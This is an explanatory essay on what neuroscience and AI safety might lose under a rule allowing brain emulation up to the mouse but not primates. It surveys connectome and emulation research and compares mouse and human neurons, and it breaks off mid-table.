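# What science and AI safety would lose if brain emulation stopped at the mouse

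## What would stopping at the mouse mean?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain or type of brain, not only its outputs. No one has yet emulated a mammal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes what supporters of brain emulation hope for. Neuroscientists could run controlled experiments on an emulated brain, and clinicians could quickly test treatments before trials in living subjects. Some people also hope for AI systems whose architecture resembles our own, which might be easier to align with human values.

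An emulation is useful because it reproduces the processes inside a brain. If those processes are what make an animal suffer, the emulation might suffer too. One response would be a mouse-level cap, which would permit whole-brain emulation up to the mouse and forbid it for primates, including humans. How much science and AI safety would lose under the cap depends on what counts as an emulation, how far the research has got, and what exactly the rule forbids.

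### Emulation and simulation

A brain simulation matches some of a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it, while an emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and illustrate it with a diary. A large language model trained on everything one person wrote in a diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

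A cap on emulation therefore does not cover language models, however human they sound, or wiring diagrams. After the release of a new map of the fruit fly's nervous system in September 2026, a developer connected the video game Doom to a simulation of the fly's neurons. According to ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026), the developer designed the link between particular cells and the game's commands, so the demonstration does not reproduce how a fly controls its body.

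There is no official list of what an emulation must include. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the survey, set a minimum. A "minimal brain emulation" must:

- cover approximately all the neurons in the brain;
- follow an accurate connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which, at the resolution of single synapses (the junctions between neurons);
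- model the diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold;
- run at the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal.

This list omits plasticity, the way connections change with activity, and neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine, for example) that alters how whole circuits respond. Both appear in a stricter standard that Max Schons, the physician who led the survey, calls "biologically faithful" emulation. That standard, described in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, also requires non-neural cells, neurons modelled in several compartments instead of as points, and a virtual body. No existing model meets it. Even a model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, since Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate measurement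 of how well a model's predictions match the living brain.

A cap could make a primate emulation illegal well before it was good enough to be very useful. The ban would presumably take effect once a model met the minimum standard, but many of the benefits need more than that. For example, a model without neuromodulation would be of little use for studying drugs that act on dopamine or serotonin, as many psychiatric drugs do.

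### From worm to human

Zanichelli and colleagues follow five organisms. The table gives the approximate neuron count and the state of the work for each, with the fly entry updated to September 2026.

| Organism | Neurons | Wiring map | Furthest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, about ten datasets | Nervous system in a virtual body, with a few behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Simple network for visually guided swimming |
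| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Nearly the whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Parts of the brain only |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Human-scale simulation with estimated wiring |

Work on the worm shows that brain emulation is limited by missing data as well as by brain size. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, and 1980s hardware could have run a model with so few neurons. Yet Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the behaviour of today's worm models as limited and often inaccurate. A wiring diagram does not show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, so modellers need recordings of living neurons to set those values. According to Schons, the best recordings capture about half the neurons of an immobilised worm,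 and less than a third when it crawls freely.

Fly emulation has gone furthest by the measure that matters here, which is using a real connectome to drive a model of nearly the whole brain. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread through the mapped connections. The neurons' firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model does not fly, learn or court. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* describes a wiring diagram of the male brain and nerve cord, published on 3 September 2026, with more than 166,000 neurons. A map of the female brain was published in 2024, and MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous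 system* (2026) presents the two maps as the first chance to compare the sexes at the level of synapses.

No mouse emulation exists. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain holds about 120,000 of the brain's 70 million neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation that builds some of the leading mouse models, could cite only models of certain regions, such as 230,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex. This makes it harder to estimate what science and AI safety would lose under the cap, because nobody has built either the mouse emulations it would allow or the human emulations it would rule out.

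In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model of the human brain with all 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, though MRI cannot resolve single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. By the definitions above, the model is a simulation, not an emulation. The Allen Institute expects a real human emulation to be a few decades away.

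According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), neuron count rises roughly 500-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and 1,200-fold from mouse to human. The cap forbids human emulation, at the end of the largest step. Monkeys fall between mice and humans and would be the first animals the cap rules out, but the field's main survey, by Zanichelli and colleagues, has little on them because it did not cover species such as marmosets and rhesus macaques.

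### Why draw the line at the mouse

The case for a cap rests on the definition of emulation. A simulation can imitate the cries of an animal in pain without containing anything like the processes that produce pain. An emulation contains those processes by design, at least down to its level of detail, so some of the reasons for thinking that the animal can suffer also apply to the model. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer running the right processes would feel anything, but someone can favour a cap without settling that dispute if they think the risk is real and the number of possible victims is large.

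The number of runs could be large because repetition is a main attraction of the technology. The Allen Institute lists "countless virtual experiments" among the technology's potential benefits. If running a depressed emulated brain once would be bad for that brain, running it a million times would be much worse. Schons hopes emulations might reveal which firing patterns make a life miserable or blissful, and a researcher who wanted to confirm the miserable pattern would probably have to run it.

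None of this singles out the mouse. Most people who worry about suffering in emulations believe that mice suffer, and some would extend their concern to fish or insects. Stopping at the mouse is a compromise. It accepts some risk of causing suffering so that researchers can study one mammalian brain, and because laboratories already use mice in huge numbers, an emulated mouse might spare living ones. It rules out emulating the animals to which people attribute the richest inner lives, including humans, the only ones that could understand what was being done to them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* makes the weaker point that ethical constraints around animal and human welfare become more complex at the scale of mouse and human brains, and it does not propose a limit.

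Philosophers have proposed other precautions. In 2021, Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. That would plausibly rule out emulating a mouse as well as a monkey. Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), argues for precautions in proportion to the risk wherever sentience is a realistic possibility, which requires judgement about particular cases. A mouse-level cap is looser than Metzinger's moratorium and cruder than Birch's approach, but a regulator could apply it without first deciding which models are conscious.

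The rule permits emulating mice and forbids emulating primates, but it leaves rats, cats and pigs undecided. Rats have about three times as many neurons as mice, and researchers have already modelled parts of the rat brain. This gap in the rule probably makes little difference to how much would be lost under the cap, since the benefits most at risk depend on a brain close to ours. It could matter if a large non-primate brain proved a useful intermediate step, because interpreting the rule to allow such brains would then leave more research open.

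### A narrow cap and a broad one

A cap could be narrow or broad. The narrow cap forbids whole-brain emulation of any primate but allows models of parts of a primate brain, so a laboratory could still build a detailed model of a patch of human visual cortex. The broad cap forbids all detailed models of primate brains, including that one. Under either cap, scientists could still record from monkeys and human patients and map their brain tissue, because that work produces data, not a running model. From here on, "the cap" means the narrow one.

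A broad cap would immediately stop regional modelling of the primate brain, but a narrow cap would stop nothing that anyone can do today. The narrow cap would allow even the Fudan simulation, which has as many neurons as a human brain, because its wiring is an estimate and the cap covers only emulations with an accurate connectome. Whether a broad cap would allow it depends on what the drafters meant by "detailed".

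Anyone drafting the narrow cap would also have to define how much of a brain counts as a whole one. In their full survey, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons, but the web edition sets the figure at 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the volume. The Berkeley fly model has over 127,000 of about 140,000 neurons, or roughly 91 per cent, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

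A few percentage points matter little for a fly, but the same counting rule has odd results in mammals. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons. That is about a seventh of the 70 million in a mouse brain, so by neuron count an entire cortex is only a region. If primate brains divide up in even roughly the same way, a laboratory could emulate a complete human cortex, the part of the brain most closely tied to reasoning and language, and stay within the narrow cap. A legislator who wanted to prevent suffering would be unlikely to accept that. The obvious fix is to lower the threshold, but each reduction brings the narrow cap closer to the broad one and rules out more research.

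### What counts as a loss

It would be easy to overstate the cost of the cap by listing everything that a human emulation might do and charging the whole list to the rule. Much of that list might come from mice, or from methods that have nothing to do with emulation. A benefit counts as lost only if all of these hold:

1. It needs a primate or human brain.
2. No substitute, meaning no other method, supplies it.
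3. It would have arrived while the cap was in force.

Epilepsy research illustrates the first condition. SciTechDaily reports that scientists can use the mouse cortex simulation to study how seizures move across the brain. If their findings hold for mammals in general, a good mouse emulation would supply them, and they would count toward the research's retained value, meaning the benefits still available under the cap. If human seizures spread differently because human neurons differ, even a perfect mouse emulation would give wrong answers about patients. That error is the species gap, the part of a wrong prediction about humans that comes from modeling another species, however accurate the model. The larger the species gap, the more benefits meet the first condition.

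A mouse emulation could not show how the brain produces speech, because mice do not talk, but other methods might. Clinicians already record from single neurons in a few patients, though only from tiny volumes of tissue, and the narrow cap would allow a detailed model of the speech areas alone. Stopping at the mouse would be a loss here only to the extent that these methods left the question unanswered or answered it later than an emulation would have.

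The condition about timing depends on the binding date, which is when the cap first forbids something that someone could otherwise do. The narrow cap cannot bind until someone is able to emulate a primate brain. If a government adopted it tomorrow and repealed it before then, it would have forbidden nothing that anyone could have done.

The test probably misses some of what would be lost. It counts only benefits that someone can name in advance, and scientific instruments often turn out to have uses that nobody predicted. It can also miss the effect on who joins the field. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and some of them joined because they wanted to emulate the human brain. Schons writes that he took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI, hoping to pass human thought and values to machines, though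 he has since become less sure of the idea. If a cap turned such people away, mouse research could slow down decades before the cap blocked any experiment.

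## What could an accurate mouse emulation deliver?

Suppose researchers had emulated a mouse brain accurately enough to trust its predictions about living mice. The cap would let them run any experiment on it, so whatever they learned about mammalian brains would count toward the retained value. They would have plenty to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues list studies in which researchers used light to control particular mouse neurons and identified groups of cells responsible for sleep, thirst, aggression and parental care. Neuroscientists learn from such studies which cells matter for a behaviour, but seldom how the rest of the brain turns those cells' activity into the behaviour.

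### Experiments that a living mouse rules out

According to Schons, emulations are unique in that researchers could manipulate them as freely as any computer model while keeping the realism of a brain. The simplest manipulation is copying. To learn how a brain injury affects learning, an experimenter now has to compare injured mice with intact ones, which also differ in other ways. Even genetically identical mice kept in standard conditions show lasting differences in how anxious, exploratory and sociable they are, so laboratories average over many animals. With an emulation, the experimenter could copy one brain, injure the copy and run both with the same random numbers, so that any difference between them would come from the injury.

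Rewinding an emulation would help researchers find out when something happens in the brain. If an emulated mouse turned left at a fork in a maze, a researcher could go back to its saved state from half a second before the turn and run it forward a hundred times, with fresh random noise in the synapses each time. If the mouse turned left in nearly every run, the saved state already contained the decision. Repeating the test from earlier and earlier states would show when the decision formed. Researchers can't do this with a living mouse, because making the choice changes the mouse and they can't restore its earlier state.

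In an accurate mouse emulation, a researcher could silence any cell or combination of cells and read the state of all the others. Researchers can already silence neurons in living mice with optogenetics, which makes selected cells respond to light. But brain tissue scatters light, and even the deepest-reaching version typically gets only 1 to 1.3 millimetres into the brain. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons near the brain's surface, roughly one in seventy of the mouse's neurons. These recordings capture two images per second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes, and researchers have to hold the mouse's head still. Microscopes light enough for a mouse to carry record only about a thousand neurons at once.

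The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups, wanted to see how a single decision task involves the whole brain. Eleven laboratories inserted electrode probes 547 times in 115 mice, covering 267 brain areas. They sampled each brain in only a few places, so the result is a composite of many brains. An emulation would provide the complete activity of one brain during one decision.

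An accurate mouse emulation could also show how learning changes a brain's wiring. To map a connectome, researchers have to kill the animal and slice up its brain, so they can't map the same brain before and after it learns something. In an emulation, they could compare every synapse before and after, provided that its connections changed as a living brain's do.

These experiments would yield predictions about living mice, and researchers would still have to check the surprising ones in animals. How often the predictions were right would depend on how accurate the emulation was. Researchers have tested some of today's partial models much more thoroughly than others.

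### One cubic millimetre of visual cortex

The largest dataset that combines a wiring map with recordings of neural activity from the same piece of mouse brain comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project of the Allen Institute, Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) present it in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

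The team showed videos to one mouse while recording about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex, in 14 sessions over six days. The neurons contained a fluorescent protein that glowed when they were active. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) lists film clips, sports footage and artificial moving patterns among the stimuli. The team then sliced the same cubic millimetre of tissue, imaged it with electron microscopes and traced the cells with software. *BioNIC* (2026) reports a total of about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. About 120,000 of the cells are neurons.

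The MICrONS dataset's value for emulation depends on how complete and correct its map is. The dataset covers about 0.2 per cent of one mouse's brain. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected the software's tracing of just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. The recordings cover excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, but not inhibitory neurons, which make firing less likely. Electron microscopy also reveals little about a cell's receptors and ion channels, which help determine how strongly the cell responds to its inputs.

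### Predicting activity without copying the wiring

A model can predict what neurons do without containing their connections. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to videos. The network receives the video and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. A shared core turns these inputs into a general description of the scene, and a final stage uses it to predict each neuron's response. The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then kept the core fixed for new mice and adjusted only the stages specific to each animal.

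The model's score was the correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses, on a scale where a perfect model would score 1 given the noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median score on unfamiliar videos passed 0.65. Networks that learned from one mouse alone needed more than an hour of data to do as well.

A harder test used kinds of stimulus absent from the training videos, such as flashing dots, still photographs and drifting striped patches. Given 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching ordinary video, the model scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11 per cent that were most selective, the model's estimate of that angle differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees.

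This model is a simulation, because its layers do not correspond to neurons or synapses. It covers only parts of the visual system, and Wang and colleagues tested it against mice that were passively watching a screen. None of the tests involved silencing cells, and the network has no obvious way to predict what silencing them would do, because it has no counterpart to the connections between them.

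Yet this model already supplies a little of what people want from emulations. Wang and colleagues fitted it to the MICrONS mouse, so researchers can still run new images through it, even though the animal is dead and its visual cortex is in slices. The fitted model also describes each neuron's responses with 512 numbers. From these numbers alone, the researchers could assign neurons to 11 anatomical types with 32 per cent accuracy, against 9 per cent by chance. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the same descriptions to predict which neurons connect, more accurately than was possible from the closeness of the cells' fibres alone.

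These results show that a neuron's behaviour carries some information about its anatomy. Building an emulation would require the reverse, predicting behaviour from anatomy, with far more than 32 per cent accuracy.

### Simulations built from individual cells

The Allen Institute's model of a column of visual cortex allows a more direct test of mechanism because it consists of model neurons joined by model synapses. It has about 52,000 detailed neurons at its centre, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The modellers inferred the connections from many separate experiments, then compared the model with electrode recordings from mice watching drifting stripes. They checked how fast each class of neuron fired and how selectively it responded to the stripes' angle and direction.

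According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model yielded predictions about how the visual cortex is wired, and independent experiments later confirmed some of them. An accurate emulation should routinely produce discoveries like these. But a later study found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex. Adjusting connection strengths and adding feedback connections improved the fit, so the original model had produced realistic firing rates partly through the wrong causes.

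The largest detailed simulation of the mouse cortex has had much less testing. It has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, and a Japanese and American team ran it in 2025 on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Each neuron is divided into hundreds of compartments, so the model follows electrical changes within cells as well as between them. The team used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* notes that nobody has a synapse-level wiring diagram of the whole mouse brain, so modellers have to use coarser maps of how brain areas connect.

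On their project website, Neulite, the simulator's developers list achievements in model size and computing efficiency, but not a match with recordings from living mice. The Allen Institute announced the simulation with a film of the cortex at rest and suggested using the simulation to study diseases such as Alzheimer's. But Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute investigator who worked on it, told GeekWire (2025) that the model lacked plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that building it on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

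The Fugaku team's advance was to simulate so many neurons in so much detail. An earlier, less detailed simulation of a mouse-sized cortex, described in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), had 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each. That makes about 50 billion synapses, nearly twice as many as in the Fugaku model.

Computing power has since moved even further ahead of the data. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on China's LineShine supercomputer. They derived the wiring from MRI scans and saved memory by regenerating synapses as needed instead of storing them all. This works only because the synapses are estimates. No simple formula could regenerate a real connectome, in which each synapse is a separate fact about one brain. Feng and colleagues claim that their system makes human-brain models practical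 for studying brain disorders, but faster computing cannot supply the missing wiring data.

The level of detail would also determine how many experiments a laboratory could run. The Fugaku simulation takes up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a mouse cortex, so an hour of activity could take up to 32 hours on the supercomputer. Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could run a whole mouse brain if each neuron were modeled as simply as possible. Many laboratories could run several copies of that model, but almost none could run the detailed one. The promise of unlimited virtual experiments therefore depends largely on whether simple neuron models are good enough.

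### The Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that ran from 2005 to 2024, is a precedent for emulation research that stops at rodents. It built detailed models of rodent brain tissue. Its most significant recent model covers part of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

The project began before large connectomes existed, so its researchers had to generate the wiring. They placed 60 types of neuron at densities measured in experiments and gave each neuron branches copied from real cells. The software formed a connection wherever the branches of two cells came close enough, then pruned the connections until their density matched experimental measurements. The researchers also adjusted the ion channels in each type of cell until the simulated cells fired like living cells in a dish.

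The model's spontaneous activity was comparable to that of a living brain, and its response to simulated whisker movements matched recordings to the millisecond. When the modellers silenced selected neurons, the model also reproduced the results of optogenetic experiments on animals. Reproducing those results is a stricter test than Wang and colleagues set for their network.

However, the team filled gaps in the data on young rats with measurements from adult rats and from mice. They also tested the model with whisker and visual stimuli, although it represents a part of the cortex that specialises in neither.

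Critics focused on the wiring. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that Blue Brain's method could make a brain realistic only in a statistical sense, because it produced possible connectomes instead of measuring an actual one. The MICrONS data strengthen his objection. The method assumed that closeness largely determines which neurons connect, but Ding and colleagues found that a neuron's function helps predict its connections even after accounting for closeness.

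A model can also match the recordings while getting their causes wrong, because different combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths can produce the same overall activity. Such a model could fail when used to predict the effect of a new drug or injury. Better wiring data would only partly solve this problem.

Blue Brain's main legacy was its methods. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, later mouse models drew substantially on its techniques for combining scattered measurements into a working model, and its researchers publicly released their simulation software and part of the rat model. Working on a larger brain would probably not have helped, since the project lacked wiring data even for rats and would have had less for monkeys or humans. Blue Brain therefore suggests that emulation research can go on for a long time without losing much by staying with rodents. It is weaker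 evidence about whether this would still be true after researchers had emulated a rodent brain.

### Questions of method

Nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Candidates include gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and glia (cells that support and regulate neurons). With an accurate mouse emulation, researchers could find out by removing details. For example, they might remove the glia and check whether the model still predicted how mice behave and how their brains respond when researchers silence a group of cells. If it did, later emulations could leave glia out. The same experiment on a living mouse would be hard to interpret, because removing the glia would also damage the neurons that depend on them.

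Smaller animals should provide some of the answers first. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy of collecting complete data on worms, fish larvae and flies to learn what matters before spending heavily on mammals. A mouse emulation would then test whether the lessons hold in a mammalian brain.

A mouse emulation would do more to show whether researchers can infer function from structure. In a tiny or transparent animal, they can hope to record nearly every neuron and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. In the gap analysis that follows their mouse chapter, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no foreseeable technology is likely to record nearly all of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Scattered light limits detailed imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Anyone who emulates a mouse will therefore have to predict how most of its neurons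 behave from their shape, connections and molecules. The same would be true of a human brain, where recording neurons is far harder.

The gap analysis proposes an initial experiment. Researchers would record electrical activity from neurons in living mice, then map the receptors at the same neurons' synapses with expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue so that a light microscope can resolve tiny structures. They could then look for the smallest set of molecules that predicts how each synapse behaves. If a handful were enough, a laboratory could stain a whole brain for those molecules and estimate the strength of synapses that nobody had recorded.

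Other problems on the list are less glamorous. Checking traced neurons by hand accounts for more than 95 per cent of the cost of an electron-microscope connectome. Wiring also differs from mouse to mouse, and no one has measured by how much. The field lacks agreed benchmarks too, so two groups that each emulated a mouse would struggle to show whose model was better.

Some solutions would carry over to larger brains more easily than others. Schons notes that the basic steps of mapping a brain (slicing, imaging and reconstructing) work well across species, while recording methods often have to be reinvented for each animal. Rules for inferring function from structure probably fall in between. An ion channel obeys the same physics in any animal, so a rule that relies on measured channels and receptors has a good chance of working in primates. A rule that software learned from statistical patterns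 in mouse cells could fail wherever primate cells differ.

Researchers could partly check this without breaking the narrow cap. Surgeons sometimes remove human brain tissue during operations, and laboratories can keep slices of it alive long enough to record from single neurons. Researchers could use the neurons' anatomy to predict their behaviour, then compare the predictions with the recordings. But errors too small to notice in one slice might add up across a whole brain. Success in the mouse would show only that these errors stay manageable across 70 million neurons. Testing whether they stay manageable across billions would require emulating a larger brain.

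Besides putting off some researchers, the cap might make the mouse emulation harder to fund. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and about $1 billion, and that success would probably lead to massive investment in human-scale emulation. If a cap ruled out that next step, funders who see the mouse mainly as a step towards human emulation might decide not to pay for it, though those who care about mouse neuroscience for its own sake would have no reason to withdraw.

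## How different are mouse and human neurons and circuits?

Findings from a mouse emulation will apply to people only where the neurons of the two species work alike. For most of the history of neuroscience, nobody could compare them in detail, because the experiments need living human neurons. Over the past decade, research teams have begun running the same experiments on slices of rodent brain and of healthy human cortex from surgical patients.

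### Cell types and genes

In *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex*, Hodge, Bakken and colleagues (2019) measured which genes were active in single cell nuclei from the human middle temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain. They used these measurements to sort the cells into types, then compared them with similar data from mice. The cell types were organized similarly enough in the two species that the researchers could pair human types with mouse types and predict properties of the human cells from their mouse counterparts. But the paired types often differed greatly in how common they were, which layers of the cortex they occupied, which genes were active and what shape the cells had.

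The similarity between mouse and human neurons is clearest in their broad classes. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review, divides the cortex's inhibitory interneurons into four main subclasses. Different interneurons tend to contact different parts of their target cells. Chandelier cells, for example, connect to the start of the target's axon. Within the classes, human cortex has more variety in at least one branch. *Synaptic Targets and Cellular Sources of CB1 Cannabinoid Receptor* describes a large expansion, relative to the mouse, of the interneuron groups that express the gene ADARB2.

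The rosehip neuron, which has large swellings on its axon that look like rosehips, may be unique to humans. According to *Neural cell diversity in the light of single-cell transcriptomics*, Boldog and colleagues discovered it in the top layer of the middle temporal gyrus. It connects to the dendrites (input branches) of pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons, and seems to control small stretches of those dendrites. *Tonic GABAA Receptor-Mediated Currents of Human Cortical GABAergic Interneurons Vary* reports that rosehip cells tend to be under stronger background inhibition than most of their neighbours. If mice have no counterpart, a model built from a mouse catalogue of cell types would leave this cell out.

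However, it is hard to establish that a cell type is new. In 2020 Krienen and colleagues reported an interneuron in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement and reward. They found it in humans, macaques and marmosets but not in mice or ferrets, according to *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities*. The cell, identified by the gene TAC3, seemed to have first evolved in primates. Then *Conservation, alteration, and redistribution of mammalian striatal interneurons* reported the same class in ferrets and pigs, and in 2026 *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* reported it in bats. In the caudate nucleus, one part of the striatum, these cells made up 32 per cent of the interneurons in primates and 11 per cent in bats.

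The mouse may therefore be the unusual animal. Searches of more than 140,000 adult mouse inhibitory neurons found no TAC3 cells, though a much larger atlas might reveal a few. The mouse-level cap doesn't settle whether pigs may be emulated. That decision would matter in practice because an emulated pig would include a type of cell that primates have and mice appear to lack.

Evidence on the genes behind serotonin signalling is weaker. *Comparing the Expression of Genes Related to Serotonin (5-HT)* compared a mouse gene atlas with a human one. Genes for making serotonin had very similar activity patterns in both species. Genes for three serotonin receptors were highly active throughout the mouse brain, but in humans only in the hippocampus and parts of the cortex. The atlases measured gene activity with different techniques, which may explain some of that difference.

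### Electrical behaviour

Human pyramidal cells are large. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex have an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 millimetres in rodents. Other things being equal, signals should take longer to cross a bigger cell.

*Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites* (Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues, 2025) found that a signal took about 1.1 milliseconds to pass between connected pyramidal cells in both human and rat cortex, even though the shortest path between cell bodies averaged about 400 micrometres in the human pairs and 260 in the rat pairs. The researchers could trace the full path in only five human and six rat pairs. Axons carried spikes at the same speed in both species, but dendrites were faster in human cells. Incoming signals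 travelled through them 26 per cent faster, and spikes spreading back from the cell body travelled 47 per cent faster.

Human pyramidal cells carry signals faster than rat cells mostly because of their shape. Their basal dendrites, the branches around the base of the cell body, are much larger. These draw current away from the cell body, which makes the voltage there change faster and speeds up signals arriving from the opposite side. When Oláh and colleagues gave model human cells a rat's basal dendrites, the speed advantage disappeared.

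Human dendrites may also compute differently. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) discusses the first electrical recordings from them, by Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues and by Gidon and colleagues. Gidon's team found that some dendrites produce a local spike when either of two inputs arrives, but not when both arrive together. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is an "exclusive or" operation, which a unit that only adds up excitatory inputs and fires above a threshold cannot perform. The same paper describes an attempt to measure complexity by training artificial neural networks to imitate detailed models of single cells. Networks of every depth imitated the rat cell better than the human one. These results come from brain slices and computer models, so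 they show what a human neuron can do but not how often a working brain uses the ability.

Some differences between mouse and human neurons reverse from one cortical layer to another, so no single correction factor would turn a mouse neuron into a human one. Several findings from layers 2 and 3 suggest that distant dendrites communicate better with the cell body in humans than in mice. But in layer 5, deeper in the cortex, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found that distant dendrites are more electrically isolated in humans, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*. HCN channels, which help to set a neuron's resting voltage and how quickly it responds, also differ by layer. Shapira and colleagues describe them as prominent in human but not mouse dendrites in the upper layers, whereas *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie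 sustained fast AP signaling* (Wilbers, Metodieva and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that human layer 5 cells have exceptionally little current through them.

A modeller also couldn't safely extrapolate from other mammals to humans. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues later compared layer 5 neurons from ten species, ranging in brain size from the Etruscan shrew to the human. According to *Beyond scaling*, across nine of the species, the number of ion channels per unit of membrane rose in proportion to neuron size. Human neurons didn't fit this pattern, and extrapolating from the other nine species would have given them too many channels.

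Differences also appear outside pyramidal cells. *HCN channels at the cell soma ensure the rapid electrical reactivity* reports that human basket cells, a common type of inhibitory interneuron, have abundant HCN channels on their cell bodies, while rodent basket cells have few. The channels shorten the delay between an incoming signal and the cell's spike. In September 2026, *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* described many narrow points along human dendrites. The paper's hypothesis is that these points divide a dendrite into compartments that process inputs separately.

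### Wiring and learning

Maps of human wiring are scarcer than recordings from single cells. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a December 2025 review, states that human cortex has 2.5 times as many interneurons as the mouse brain. This must refer to the proportion of neurons that are interneurons, since the human cortex has over 200 times as many neurons as an entire mouse brain. The review also reports an expansion of the interneurons that target other interneurons, but the wiring between interneurons and pyramidal cells looks similar across species.

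The extra interneurons could matter a good deal. When one interneuron inhibits another, it releases the second one's targets from inhibition, so a larger network of these connections gives the cortex more ways to switch activity on indirectly. A model with human numbers of cells but mouse wiring rules would connect the extra interneurons incorrectly.

The two largest maps don't allow a clean comparison, because the mouse map comes from visual cortex and the human one from temporal cortex. A difference between them could reflect the species, the region or the individual.

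Learning rules may differ as well. *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents* lists spike-timing-dependent plasticity among the known differences between human and rodent cortex. Under this rule, a connection strengthens or weakens depending on which of the two neurons it joins fires first and by how much. An emulation with the wrong rule might start out accurate but diverge from the real brain as it learned.

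### A human neuron with mouse channels

Wilbers and colleagues ran a simple version of an experiment in which a modeller has a perfect scan of a human pyramidal cell but no measurements of its ion channels, and uses values from mice instead.

A spike begins when sodium channels open and let charge into the cell. The channels then inactivate, meaning they shut and cannot reopen until they recover. A neuron that fires repeatedly starts each new spike with fewer usable channels, so its spikes rise more slowly.

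Wilbers and colleagues compared cells from layers 2 and 3 of human and mouse cortex, making them fire 200 spikes at 70 per second. By the end, the human cells' spikes were rising at 75 per cent of their original speed and the mouse cells' at 56 per cent. To find out why, they pulled small patches of membrane from the cell bodies, measured the currents through them, and put the resulting channel properties into a model neuron.

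| | Human | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
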